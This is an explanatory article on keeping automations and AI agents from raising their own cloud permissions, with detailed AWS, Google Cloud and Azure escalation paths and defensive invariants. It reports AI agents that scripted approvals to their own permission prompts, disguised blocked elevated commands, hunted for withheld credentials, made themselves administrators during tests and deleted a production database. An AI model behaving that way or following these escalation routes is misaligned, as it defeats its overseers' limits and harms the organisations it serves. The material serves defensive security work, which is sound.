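# Preventing automations from raising their own privileges: invariants and enforcement in workflow platforms

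## What an automation is allowed to do, and how that can grow

An automation is a program that acts without a person directing each step. Examples include scheduled workflows, pipeline jobs, bots, and AI agents, which use a language model to choose the next action. Companies use automations to release software, move records between systems and manage cloud servers, which requires permission to read and change things. Some permissions let their holder obtain more permissions, so an automation that has one can finish a run with more power than anyone meant to give it. This can happen because an attacker took control of it, because it had a bug, or because a language model chose a series of steps that nobody foresaw. Platform designers try to prevent this with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no permitted action can make false. Here, the invariant is that an automation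 cannot widen its own authority while it runs.

### Identities, permissions and a release workflow

Access control starts from an identity, which is the account or role under which a system recognises an actor. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a "principal". They define a permission as one particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write it. A policy connects permissions to identities. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, administrators attach a policy document to an identity or a resource, and AWS evaluates the relevant policies whenever an identity makes a request. A role is an identity that belongs to no particular person or program, but that either can take on temporarily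 to act with its permissions. A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a program presents to show which identity is making a request.

In GitHub, a workflow is an automated process that a team defines in a file stored in the same repository as its code. A workflow starts in response to an event, such as a new commit, a scheduled time, or a person pressing a button. Each execution is called a run and consists of jobs, which consist of steps. GitHub creates a new token for each job that works only on the repository containing the workflow and expires when the job ends.

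Suppose a small company keeps its code on GitHub and has one function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs code whenever something calls it. The company's release workflow follows the pattern in AWS's *Using GitHub Actions to deploy Lambda functions*, with a build step added. When a developer pushes a change to the main branch, the workflow reads the repository, builds the code, and sends AWS a signed token from GitHub. AWS checks the token and issues temporary credentials for a role, the "deploy role". The workflow uses those credentials to replace the function's code with the new build.

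The deploy role is therefore the workflow's run-as identity on AWS, the identity under which its steps execute there. The function has a different one, its "execution role", which it uses to read the customer database, say. Such a split is normal. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* notes that workloads typically run with different permissions from those of the developer who creates them. (IAM, for Identity and Access Management, is the AWS permission system.)

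### Effective and reachable permissions

An identity's effective permissions are what it can do now, after all policies and limits apply. In the simple case, they are the intersection of what the policies grant and what the limits allow. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user whose policy allows her to create other users. Her permissions boundary, a second policy that caps what the first can grant, allows only storage, monitoring and virtual servers. The two policies have no action in common, so she can do nothing.

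Reachable permissions are everything an automation could come to be able to do through a sequence of its own permitted actions. The two sets can lie far apart, as the release workflow shows. Suppose its deploy role may do three things: update the function's code, update the function's configuration, and pass a role to the function, meaning choose which role the function runs under. These are ordinary. Travis CI, a build service, gives customers a deployment policy with the same three permissions, confined to one named function and one named role. Now suppose that an engineer at the company, tired of editing the policy, puts a wildcard where the role's name should be. The workflow can then do the following:

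1. It changes the function's configuration so that the function runs under an administrator role that already exists in the account. AWS checks whether the deploy role may pass that role, finds the wildcard and allows the change.
2. It replaces the function's code with a few lines that attach an administrator policy to the deploy role.
3. It waits for something to call the function, perhaps a customer's request or a timer.
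4. Lambda runs the new code under the administrator role, and the deploy role comes out with full control of the account.

The path works only if the Lambda service is allowed to use the administrator role and that role is in the same account. But an auditor who listed the deploy role's effective permissions before step 1 would have found only three entries, none of which mentioned administration.

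Removing the wildcard closes this path but leaves a shorter one. As Grzelak (2026) explains in *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*, the check on passing a role happens only when someone assigns a role. The function already has an execution role, so anyone who can put code into the function can use that role with no further check. How much an attacker gains depends on the account. *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) describes the limits on an attack that uses permission to update function code: it is impossible if the account has no functions, gains nothing if the functions have no role, and does not lead directly to administrator rights if the roles are weak. If nothing ever calls the function, the planted code never runs. The release workflow, by design, updates a function that exists, has a role and is called by customers, so only the strength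 of the execution role limits what the workflow can reach.

Attackers have used a deployment role in this way, by a somewhat different route. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a 2025 breach in which malware in a software package stole a developer's GitHub token. The intruders used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment, where they found a service account's credentials. Through that account, they obtained temporary AWS credentials for the role that the company's GitHub workflows used for deployment. That role could create cloud resources from templates, including new roles, so the intruders submitted a template whose only purpose was to create a role with administrator rights. They went from the stolen token to full control in less than 72 hours, then copied files and shut down production servers and databases.

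### Escalation, least privilege and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation is the use of permissions one has to gain permissions one lacks. The four steps above are an example, and engineers call such a sequence an escalation path. The gain need not be administrator rights: Datadog Security Labs also count a move from one ordinary identity to another, which matters if the second can read sensitive data that the first cannot. Nor does it take a flaw in the platform. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* attributes these paths to the way customers configure their own accounts. (Some research on AI agents uses the term more widely; *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to any action beyond the minimum that the user's query requires.)

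Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. Jerome Saltzer stated it in 1974 for "every program and every privileged user" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). For the release workflow, it means permission to update one function, not every function in the account. Companies have mostly applied the principle by job role, since nobody could reset a person's permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this for agents, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text and the software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

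Least privilege alone does not fully limit what an automation can reach. A release workflow needs permission to update the function's code, and through that code it can use the permissions of the execution role. It helps to reduce the execution role's permissions, and to check what each of the workflow's permissions could lead to as well as whether the job needs it.

A confused deputy is a privileged program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When a user named the billing file,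 the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Making the compiler refuse that one filename would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. He preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he already had one.

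Neither the user nor the compiler in this story gained a permission, but the user's reach grew. An account of what an automation can reach must therefore include what it can get other programs to do for it.

AI agents fit the pattern closely. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a case in which an agent accesses a resource that it is permitted to access but the user is not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, does so. The instruction may also come from someone who is not a user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent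 that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can verify who called it but cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

### The invariant in two strengths

Reach(*a*) is the set of permissions an automation *a* can reach. The strict form of the invariant requires Reach(*a*) to equal the permissions granted to *a* at the start, so no sequence of its actions can give it a new permission.

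Our release workflow fails this test even without the wildcard. It can put code into the function, so it can act with the permissions of the execution role, which can read a customer database that the deploy role cannot. The company could meet the strict form by limiting the execution role to the deploy role's permissions, but then either the function could not do its work or the deploy role would need access to customer data.

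The bounded form is looser. It allows permissions to grow up to a ceiling C(*a*), a maximum fixed by someone outside the automation's control:

Reach(*a*) ⊆ C(*a*), and nothing in C(*a*) allows a change to C(*a*).

The release workflow's ceiling would contain the permissions of both roles. That describes what the company has entrusted to the workflow more accurately than the three entries in the deploy role's policy do.

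Without the second condition, the first restricts nothing. Suppose the ceiling included permission to edit the document that defines the ceiling. The automation could rewrite the document to allow everything and then take every permission, without ever exceeding the ceiling in force at the time. With the second condition, the automation starts within the ceiling and each action it takes leaves the ceiling unchanged. Since the platform grants nothing above the ceiling, the automation is still within it after any number of actions.

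"A change" has to include removal as well as editing, and indirect routes as well as direct ones. In an AWS example, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang's own boundary prevents him from editing the two policies that serve as boundaries, his and the one for new users, and from removing anyone's boundary. A simpler boundary in another AWS example gives the same protection by allowing no IAM actions. But Zhang can still create a user with access to storage that he cannot open himself, and AWS says that María is in effect trusting him with that storage. He can also create access keys for every user except María. If the company had a second administrator with an ordinary user account, Zhang could create a key for that account and act as that administrator, free of his own boundary. Limiting an identity's effective permissions therefore limits what it can reach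 only if the other identities it can create or take over are suitably limited too.

Two proposals for AI agents take the bounded form because an agent's needs change during a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an agent a small baseline of authority and lets it acquire more within an envelope that the owner defines. The extra authority lapses when a lease expires or a budget runs out. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets authority rise on evidence of good performance, up to a ceiling that only a new grant from the user can raise. If evidence could raise the ceiling, an agent might be able to raise it itself by manufacturing that evidence, for example by producing its own record of passed tests.

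### What "at runtime" adds

The rule has to hold through every action of a run, and reviewing the workflow beforehand is not enough to establish that. For example, a reviewer might check the release workflow on Monday and correctly find its reach acceptable. If a colleague fixing an outage on Tuesday gives the execution role administrator rights, the workflow can now reach those rights unless a boundary also caps the execution role, even though nobody has changed the workflow or the deploy role. Similarly, Hardy says the code of the Tymshare compiler was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence.

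A run can also last long enough for someone to withdraw a permission it had at the start. GitHub, for example, allows a job on a customer's own machine to run for up to five days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when agents delegate to one another in long chains, revoking a permission mid-task must interrupt them, which a check at the start cannot do. Microsoft advises every downstream service to check the caller's role and scope again on each call, rather than rely on the program that coordinates the agents to have done so.

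Checking each call against an automation's current permissions is necessary but not sufficient, because those permissions may have grown to include actions they never should have. In the four-step path above, AWS evaluated every request and correctly allowed each one under its policies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap for agents, in which each tool call is authorised but the sequence as a whole goes beyond what anyone intended. To enforce the invariant at runtime, the platform has to compare each action with a fixed reference, either the original grant or the ceiling, and refuse any action that would take the automation past it. With a conventional workflow, a reviewer can read the steps in advance and look for such an action. An AI agent chooses its steps during the run, so the platform has to be ready for any sequence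 that the agent's permissions allow.

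## Why automations should not hold permissions that let them raise their own

Suppose the engineer who put the wildcard in the release workflow's policy leaves it there and adds safeguards instead. The workflow now needs a manager's approval before it deletes anything, and a colleague reads its logs every Friday. Both are sensible, but the workflow can still make itself an administrator of the AWS account, and an administrator can delete things without asking and turn the logging off. The argument for withholding such permissions generalises from cases like this:

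1. An identity that can raise its own permissions already has, in effect, the highest level it can reach.
2. Every other limit on it, including reviews and approvals, therefore holds only as long as it does not use that power.
3. Automations read untrusted input, run unattended, act fast and can be wrong about their task, so nobody can count on them not to use it.
4. One injected instruction, bug or misjudged goal can then cost as much as a compromised administrator.

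### Limits that an automation could remove

The first premise needs the words "in effect" because escalation takes several steps, and AWS can log some of them. A company that monitors those logs therefore has some chance to intervene, which it would not have if the workflow held administrator rights from the start. But reviewing the logs weekly is little use when escalation may take only minutes.

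The highest level an automation can reach may also be well below administrator, so the comparison with a compromised administrator is exact only for automations whose reach includes administration. For the rest, the potential damage is whatever someone could do with everything in Reach(*a*).

The second premise is too broad, because some limits lie outside the automation's reach. Backups in a separate account that trusts none of the company's roles would survive a rogue workflow, and so would an approval system that none of those roles can administer. But an approval offers little protection if the automation can supply it. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that tried to start a second agent with permission checks switched off. When the software refused, the model started the second agent with ordinary checks and wrote a script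 that answered "yes" to its permission prompts, so the approval step ran without a person taking part.

Written instructions are an even weaker safeguard. Microsoft warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that an agent "will only do X", instead of hard limits on its access. In about 0.2% of training episodes, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview widen its access when something blocked it, and prompts asking it not to did not always prevent this.

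### People and fixed scripts

The first two premises also apply to human administrators. Someone who can edit her own policy effectively has every permission in the account, and the company relies on her restraint. Part of the third premise applies too, since administrators open emails from strangers and misunderstand requests. The argument therefore also supports keeping the number of human administrators small. A company needs someone who can repair the permission system, but it can withhold such rights from a release workflow with almost no disadvantage, because releasing software does not require them.

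A person also usually notices that she is about to make herself an administrator, and works slowly enough for a colleague to object. Microsoft points out that agents chain actions across several systems with no single person approving each step. Dern (2025) argues in *AI Agents* that an agent that can assign itself more access will probably do so without considering whether it should. In Dern's hypothetical example, developers give a cost-cutting agent permission to shut down idle servers and, by mistake, permission to edit access policies. When the agent is denied access, it creates a new identity with the access it lacks and never deletes that identity. Dern also writes that one misconfigured agent can create dozens of privileged identities a day, but offers no data to support this. The article explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how common it is, and it first appeared on the site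 of Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities.

One part of the third premise applies less to a deterministic script, which follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. If AWS refuses a request, the script fails or retries, and it does not look for another way in unless somebody programmed it to. Scripts are still exposed to injection and bugs, and those risks are enough for the argument to hold. A build script runs code from the repository and from outside packages, so whoever controls that code can act as the script's run-as identity. In the breach that Google Cloud described, the intruders needed only an ordinary deployment role, not an AI agent.

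Agents have more ways to receive a harmful instruction. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* lists several, including the user's request, tool results, retrieved documents and the actions of other agents in the same system. The paper, from January 2026, also assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when adversarial input prompts them, which events later that year contradicted.

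### Agents that widened their access with no attacker involved

Anthropic's April account is the most detailed one from everyday work. Its staff used early versions of Mythos Preview internally, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. When a task needed something the model could not reach, it sometimes searched for credentials or tried to raise its permissions. In several cases it gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services and source control. In another case, a safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the elevation and tried again, and another check stopped it.

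Anthropic's monitoring found these attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, a company whose agents produced 100,000 completions a day would see fewer than ten attempts daily. Many attempts failed, and none of those detected was subtle, although this kind of monitoring would be more likely to miss subtle ones.

For this argument, the circumstances of the attempts matter more than their rate. Attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. A permission that lets an agent overturn a refusal is therefore most dangerous just after a refusal, when the platform depends on its limits holding.

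Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company adjusted the training, and describes the final version as greatly improved but not entirely free of the tendency. It had tested an early version for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. That test missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring real use.

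Two shorter reports describe the same behavior. According to NDTV, an Anthropic report from early 2026 on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. A post on Anthropic's engineering blog gives an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, of an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

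The most serious case happened at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that were taking cybersecurity tests inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had given them access to an internal package service so they could install software. Many research workloads used the same credential for that service, according to OpenAI's technical report. On June 26, 2026, agents exploited a flaw in the service and became its administrators. An alert the next day led staff to the test, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. The service failed on July 4. Responders then found the compromise, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new workloads.

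Testing resumed on July 7. Within a week, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and had regained administrator access to the rebuilt package service. On July 19, they gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached secrets stored in its cloud. An alert about unusual identity-related calls that day led OpenAI to shut the test down. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The agents left traces, but 23 days passed between their first escalation and the alert that ended the test.

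OpenAI attributes part of this behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve and would not abandon. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Some agents recognised that they were overstepping. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against reaching its goal. Whether an agent recognises a limit is therefore a poor guide to whether it will respect it.

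This case differs from ordinary business use because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and their task was to exploit software. The agents also gained their rights mainly through software flaws rather than granted permissions, so a perfect permission policy would not have stopped them.

A third case happened at PocketOS, a small company. The detailed account is a post by P0 Security, which sells access-management software, reproduced in Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did*. A coding agent that could read the company's files found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had given the agent the token, which allowed any operation because Railway offered no narrower kind. Permission to read files was therefore enough to give the agent access to the whole database. Neha Duggal, who wrote the post, dates the incident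 to April 25, 2026, and writes that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. No human reviewer could have stepped in during that time.

Few cases of automations raising their own permissions are well documented. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but most of them concern models that left a test environment or entered another organisation's systems. Those are serious containment failures, but they are weaker evidence about permissions within a company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one of these incidents, which also shows that restraint is possible, an Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it determined that the account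 it had entered was unrelated to its test.

No agent in the three main cases edited its own policy using a permission it had been granted. The closest example is Anthropic's model, which sometimes tried to start a job with looser permissions when its sandbox was too restrictive, much as the release workflow could choose a stronger role for its function. The cases support the third premise well because they show agents seeking access after a refusal without being prompted to, though they do not show how often an agent would use a permission to raise its own privileges. But an agent that will search for a stray credential or disguise a forbidden command has an easier option if its policy allows it to grant itself access.

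Better models may not remove the problem, because an agent that resists injected instructions can still misjudge situations on its own. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for resisting injected instructions, but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

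### Automations whose job is to manage permissions

Some automations exist to change permissions. A provisioning system creates cloud accounts and the roles inside them, an onboarding workflow gives a new employee access to the right systems, and an incident-response tool may have to lock a stolen account at any hour. If no automation could change permissions, people would have to do all this work by hand. A team with a deadline might then run the job under a shared administrator account. The team would be worse off than before, because the automation would have full rights and no one could tell from the logs who had acted.

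Microsoft warns about both habits, though it does not measure how often they follow from a refusal. It says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent a broad administrator role to unblock a pilot project and never revisit the role. It also says that when several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which of them acted, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete.

The objection is a good reason not to ban all permission management, but the invariant is narrower than that. An onboarding workflow that adds a new salesperson to the sales group gains no privileges by doing so. It breaks the invariant if it can add its own account, or another account it controls, to the administrators' group.

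Let *G* be the set of permissions that the workflow *a* may hand out. Someone else has to fix *G*, for instance with a permissions boundary, and the workflow must be unable to edit it or to name itself as a recipient. If the workflow also cannot act as the people it serves, *G* may safely contain permissions that lie outside its own ceiling. It could give a payroll clerk access to salaries that it cannot read. If it can act as them, everything in *G* is within its own reach, and the bounded invariant requires

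*G* ⊆ C(*a*).

The AWS example of María and Zhang has this problem, because Zhang can create keys for other users. Onboarding workflows can easily have it too, because a program that creates an account often also sets the first password. The company can avoid the problem by having the employee set the password through a channel the workflow cannot read.

It is harder to set a permission ceiling for incident response because nobody knows beforehand what an emergency will require. Much of the work involves removing access, such as by disabling an account or revoking a token. These actions do not expand the tool's own permissions as long as it cannot remove the policies that limit it, but they can still do damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by taking further actions based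 on it. An agent that could also raise its own permissions might respond to each failed repair by granting itself more access.

When a repair requires more access, Microsoft recommends approving the change separately and granting extra rights that expire when the job ends. A service may stay down while the request waits for approval. A company that cannot accept this delay can approve a narrow set of emergency permissions in advance, but the tool's maximum access then always includes them, and the company should judge the tool's risk on that basis.

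A provisioning system that has to create administrators is the hardest case, because *G* then includes administration itself. The company can restrict the system to accounts other than the one it runs in and prevent it from logging in as the administrators it creates. Otherwise, the system should only submit requests, and a separate identity that it cannot control should decide whether to carry them out.

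## How escalation paths arise in cloud identity systems

A provisioning system is meant to change permissions, but nobody at the company intended to give the release workflow a route to administrator rights. The wildcard in its policy creates one because of two features that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure share. First, permissions are themselves resources, which people and programs change through the same interface as servers and databases. Second, the platforms run customers' code under identities that the customer chooses.

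### Permissions behind the same interface as servers

On AWS, a request to edit a policy looks much like a request to start a server. The caller signs both with the same credentials, and the same system decides whether to allow them. This is convenient because a company can describe its servers and roles in one template and have CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds resources from templates, create them together. It also means that policies list permission to change permissions in the same way as any other permission.

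The intruders in the breach that Google Cloud described relied on this when they had CloudFormation create their administrator role. CloudFormation requires callers to acknowledge that a template will create roles, but callers do so by setting an option in the same request, and the intruders set it. Google Cloud advises companies to let a deployment identity update existing infrastructure but not create new sets of resources, and to remove its standing permission to create roles. Removing that permission matters more, because an identity that can create roles can also add one through an update.

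### Choosing the identity that code runs under

The company's function has to keep working after the developer who set it up has signed out, so it can't depend on her permissions. For most AWS services, someone passes a role to the service once, during setup, and the service assumes that role whenever it needs to. The company could instead store a password alongside the program, but anyone who could read the program's files could copy the password.

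To pass a role, the caller needs a permission called iam:PassRole, which lists the roles that the caller may hand over. AWS's documentation gives the example of Alice, who may not use S3, the AWS storage service. If she can pass a role that has access to S3, the service that receives the role can work with files there on her behalf. AWS leaves it to administrators to prevent this. Its check establishes whether the role is on the caller's list, and does not compare the role's permissions with the caller's. (Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, does make such a comparison when someone creates a role.)

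Administrators can also restrict which service or resource may receive a role. AWS recommends a different role for each workload, so that no single role has the permissions needed by several. Passing a role is not logged separately, so an investigator has to find the request that created or changed the resource and check which role was specified.

### Five kinds of path

Pathfinding.cloud, the public catalogue that Datadog Security Labs launched in December 2025, sorts AWS escalation paths into five categories.

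The shortest paths are self-escalation, in which an identity edits its own permissions. Suppose the deploy role could create new versions of the policy attached to it. AWS keeps several versions of a policy and enforces the default one. Changing the default normally takes a separate permission, but Rhino Security Labs points out that the request that creates a version can also make it the default without that permission. The workflow could therefore write a version that allows everything and become an administrator in one request. An identity that can only change the default can still escalate by restoring an old version, if that version granted more permissions.

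In the category called principal access, an automation directly obtains another identity's credentials. It might create an access key, a long-lived credential that lets a program act as a particular user. AWS allows each user two keys, so this fails if the user already has both. Otherwise, any existing key keeps working and the user may notice nothing. Roles have no access keys, but each has a trust policy that lists who may take on the role. An automation that can edit the trust policy can add itself to the list.

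In a third kind of path, an automation passes a stronger role to a new resource. For example, an automation that can pass roles and start virtual servers could start one with an administrator role and a script that runs when the server boots. AWS supplies the role's temporary credentials to programs on the server, so the script can act as an administrator. This works only if the role trusts EC2, the AWS virtual server service, and the company has put the role in an instance profile, which is the form that servers accept. Datadog Security Labs groups these paths together because the steps are the same whether the new resource is a server, a function or a tool for AI agents.

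The automation can also change a resource that already has a role, as the release workflow does when it updates the function's code. AWS doesn't check for permission to pass a role in this case, because the resource keeps its existing role. The automation doesn't always need to change the resource. Rhino Security Labs describes a path through SageMaker, AWS's machine learning service, where customers run code in online notebooks. A single permission lets the automation create a link to an existing notebook, and anyone who opens the link can run commands with the notebook's role.

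The last category, credential access, covers secrets that someone has left where an automation can read them. For example, an automation with permission to list an account's functions can also read their settings, where developers often leave passwords and keys. The category was empty at launch because the catalogue's author was unsure whether it belonged. Reading the settings gains an automation access only if developers left usable secrets there, which cannot be determined from the account's policies. But an automation that finds a working key expands its access just as one that creates a key does. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database using a token it had found in a file.

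A search of the company's policies for identity-management permissions will find those that allow self-escalation, principal access and role passing. It will miss permissions to update a function's code or read its settings, because AWS classes both as ordinary Lambda permissions.

### One path through the release workflow

Suppose the release workflow has no wildcard, but a colleague fixing an outage has given the function's execution role administrator rights. The deploy role still has its three permissions, limited to one function and one named role. Suppose also that an attacker has planted malware in a third-party package that the build step downloads.

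1. During the build, the malware adds a few lines to the function's code.
2. The workflow sends the build to Lambda. AWS checks that the deploy role may update this function's code, and stores the new version.
3. A customer's request invokes the function. Lambda takes on the execution role and gives its temporary credentials to the code.
4. The added lines attach an administrator policy to the deploy role, and the rest of the code answers the customer as usual.
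5. The deploy role now has full control of the account, and malware in the next build can use it.

Step 2 would fail if the function did not exist, because the workflow would have nothing to update and no permission to create a function. The company might later grant that permission so that the workflow could handle first releases. The workflow could then create a function and pass it the named role, and the escalation path would run through a new resource.

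If the function existed but had no role, the planted code would run in step 3 without any AWS credentials, and AWS would refuse the request in step 4. This would give the company little protection, because its deploy role is allowed to change the function's configuration. Malware with the deploy role's credentials could first attach the named role to the function.

If nothing invoked the function, the planted code would never run and the path would end at step 2. An automation that also had permission to invoke the function could run the code, and Datadog Security Labs lists this combination of permissions as a separate variant. Without that permission, an automation may still be able to connect the function to an event source. In a similar path listed by Rhino Security Labs, an attacker links a function to a database table and then adds a row to trigger it.

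If the execution role were weaker, AWS would also refuse step 4, but the planted code could still read the customer database. Datadog Security Labs therefore records two sets of conditions for each path, one for reaching administrator rights and one for gaining any new permission.

Some measures that appear to close the path leave it open. The company could stop the workflow from listing functions and roles, but an attacker might learn their names from another compromised identity. Removing permission to update the function's code also fails if the workflow can still change the function's configuration. Rhino Security Labs show that an attacker can then add code through a layer, a package of shared code that Lambda stores separately from the function. Attaching a layer requires only the configuration permission, and the layer can come from the attacker's own AWS account. In their example,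 the function is written in Python, and the layer contains a doctored copy of a library that the function already uses. Python finds this copy before the genuine one and runs it.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a real intrusion in which every condition held. On November 28, 2025, an intruder used an AWS user's keys, which the victim had left in publicly readable storage. The victim had probably created this user for an automation that ran AI tasks through Lambda functions. The user could change functions but was not an administrator, and AWS refused the intruder's attempts to assume roles with names like "sysadmin".

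The intruder then turned to an existing function whose execution role had administrator rights and replaced its code three times. The first version targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator. The last version created a key for an actual administrator and returned it in the function's output. Lambda stops a function after three seconds by default, so the intruder also used the configuration permission to raise the limit to 30. The intruder went from stealing the first keys to running that code in eight minutes.

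Brucato and Clark suggest a further condition that a company can add deliberately. Lambda can keep numbered versions of a function's code, and customers' requests can go through an alias that points to one of them. New code then does nothing in production until someone moves the alias. For the release workflow, this helps only if a different identity moves the alias, since malware in a workflow with permission to both update the code and move the alias would use both permissions.

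### How the catalogue grew from 21 paths to 65

In 2018, Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published a list of 21 ways to escalate privileges on AWS, building on earlier work by the security company CyberArk. IAM Vulnerable, a 2021 suite of deliberately insecure AWS setups for practice, covered 31. Pathfinding.cloud listed 65 when it launched in December 2025.

These figures count documented paths, and part of the growth is better record-keeping, so the threefold rise over seven years does not mean that AWS became three times as dangerous. Most of the paths added in 2021 were already known, because they came from the source code of an existing scanning tool. The catalogue also gives variants their own entries. For example, one path uses a CloudFormation feature that creates the same resources in several accounts or regions. It closely resembles a path on the 2018 list, but nobody had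 documented it.

New services that run customers' code add escalation paths because they have to give that code an identity, which on AWS usually means accepting a role from the caller. Anyone who can pass a suitable role and create the new kind of resource then has another way to run code under that role. If the service also lets customers change the code later, it may add a path that doesn't require passing a role.

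Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents, is a recent example. Its code interpreter is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs. An automation that can pass a role, create an interpreter and use it can run its own program there with the role's permissions. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* also covers agent runtimes and browsers, which can be assigned a role in the same way. A team that builds agents on AgentCore may need these permissions for ordinary work, so the company has to control which roles the team can pass.

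A new service can use only the roles that trust it. AgentCore, for example, cannot use an administrator role that trusts only EC2. An escalation path appears when a company creates a role that trusts the new service, and such roles can have extensive permissions from the start. According to Rhino Security Labs, a role created through SageMaker's web console comes with broad read and write access to several other AWS services. The caller also needs permission to use the new service. Some companies grant it from the day the service launches, because their policies allow everything except a list of forbidden actions.

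Datadog's researchers confirmed that the listed paths work by building a small insecure AWS setup for each one, with a script that carries out the escalation from start to finish (Datadog Security Labs, *Pathfinding Labs*, 2026). Art, who wrote the catalogue, reports finding over a dozen new paths by having language models propose candidates (*Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, 2026). Some of the models' candidates did not work, so Art tested each one in the same kind of setup before publishing it.

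A real account can have many more than 65 routes, because an automation can follow one path after another. In one of the Datadog setups, a user can take on a first role, which can take on a second, which can take on a third that has access to a storage bucket. The bucket appears only in the third role's policy, but the user and all three roles can reach it. In other setups, the route crosses from a company's development account into its production account.

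### The same patterns in Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, programs run as service accounts, which Google Cloud describes as both identities that hold permissions and resources that others can hold permissions over. An allow policy on each resource lists who may do what with it. Azure's closest equivalent to a service account is a managed identity, whose credentials Azure manages for a server or an app. Azure grants permissions through role assignments, which give an identity a role over some part of a company's resources. Programs can also sign in as applications registered in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity directory, using a secret or a certificate.

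| Kind of path | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one's own permissions | Write a new version of one's own policy | Add oneself to a project's allow policy | Create a role assignment for oneself |
| Obtain another identity's credentials | Create an access key for another user | Create a key for a service account | Add a secret to another application |
| Start code under a stronger identity | Pass a role to a new server | Attach a service account to a new server | Attach a managed identity to a new server |
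| Change what existing code does | Update a function that has a role | Edit a pipeline that has a service account | Run a command on a server that has a managed identity |
| Read stored credentials | Find a key in a function's settings | Find a service account key in a file | Find an application's secret in an app's settings |

Google's counterpart to iam:PassRole is a permission called actAs, which a user needs to attach a service account to a resource. Google Cloud acknowledges that several of its services used to not check for it. Its managed version of Airflow, a tool for scheduling workflows, let users attach any service account in the project. App Engine, which hosts web applications, let them deploy code that ran as a default service account, and that account automatically received a role that could change most things in the project. Google now requires the check, but organisations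 whose users depended on the old behaviour keep it until they turn it off. In those organisations, an auditor who looks only for actAs will miss some of the people and programs that can run code as a service account.

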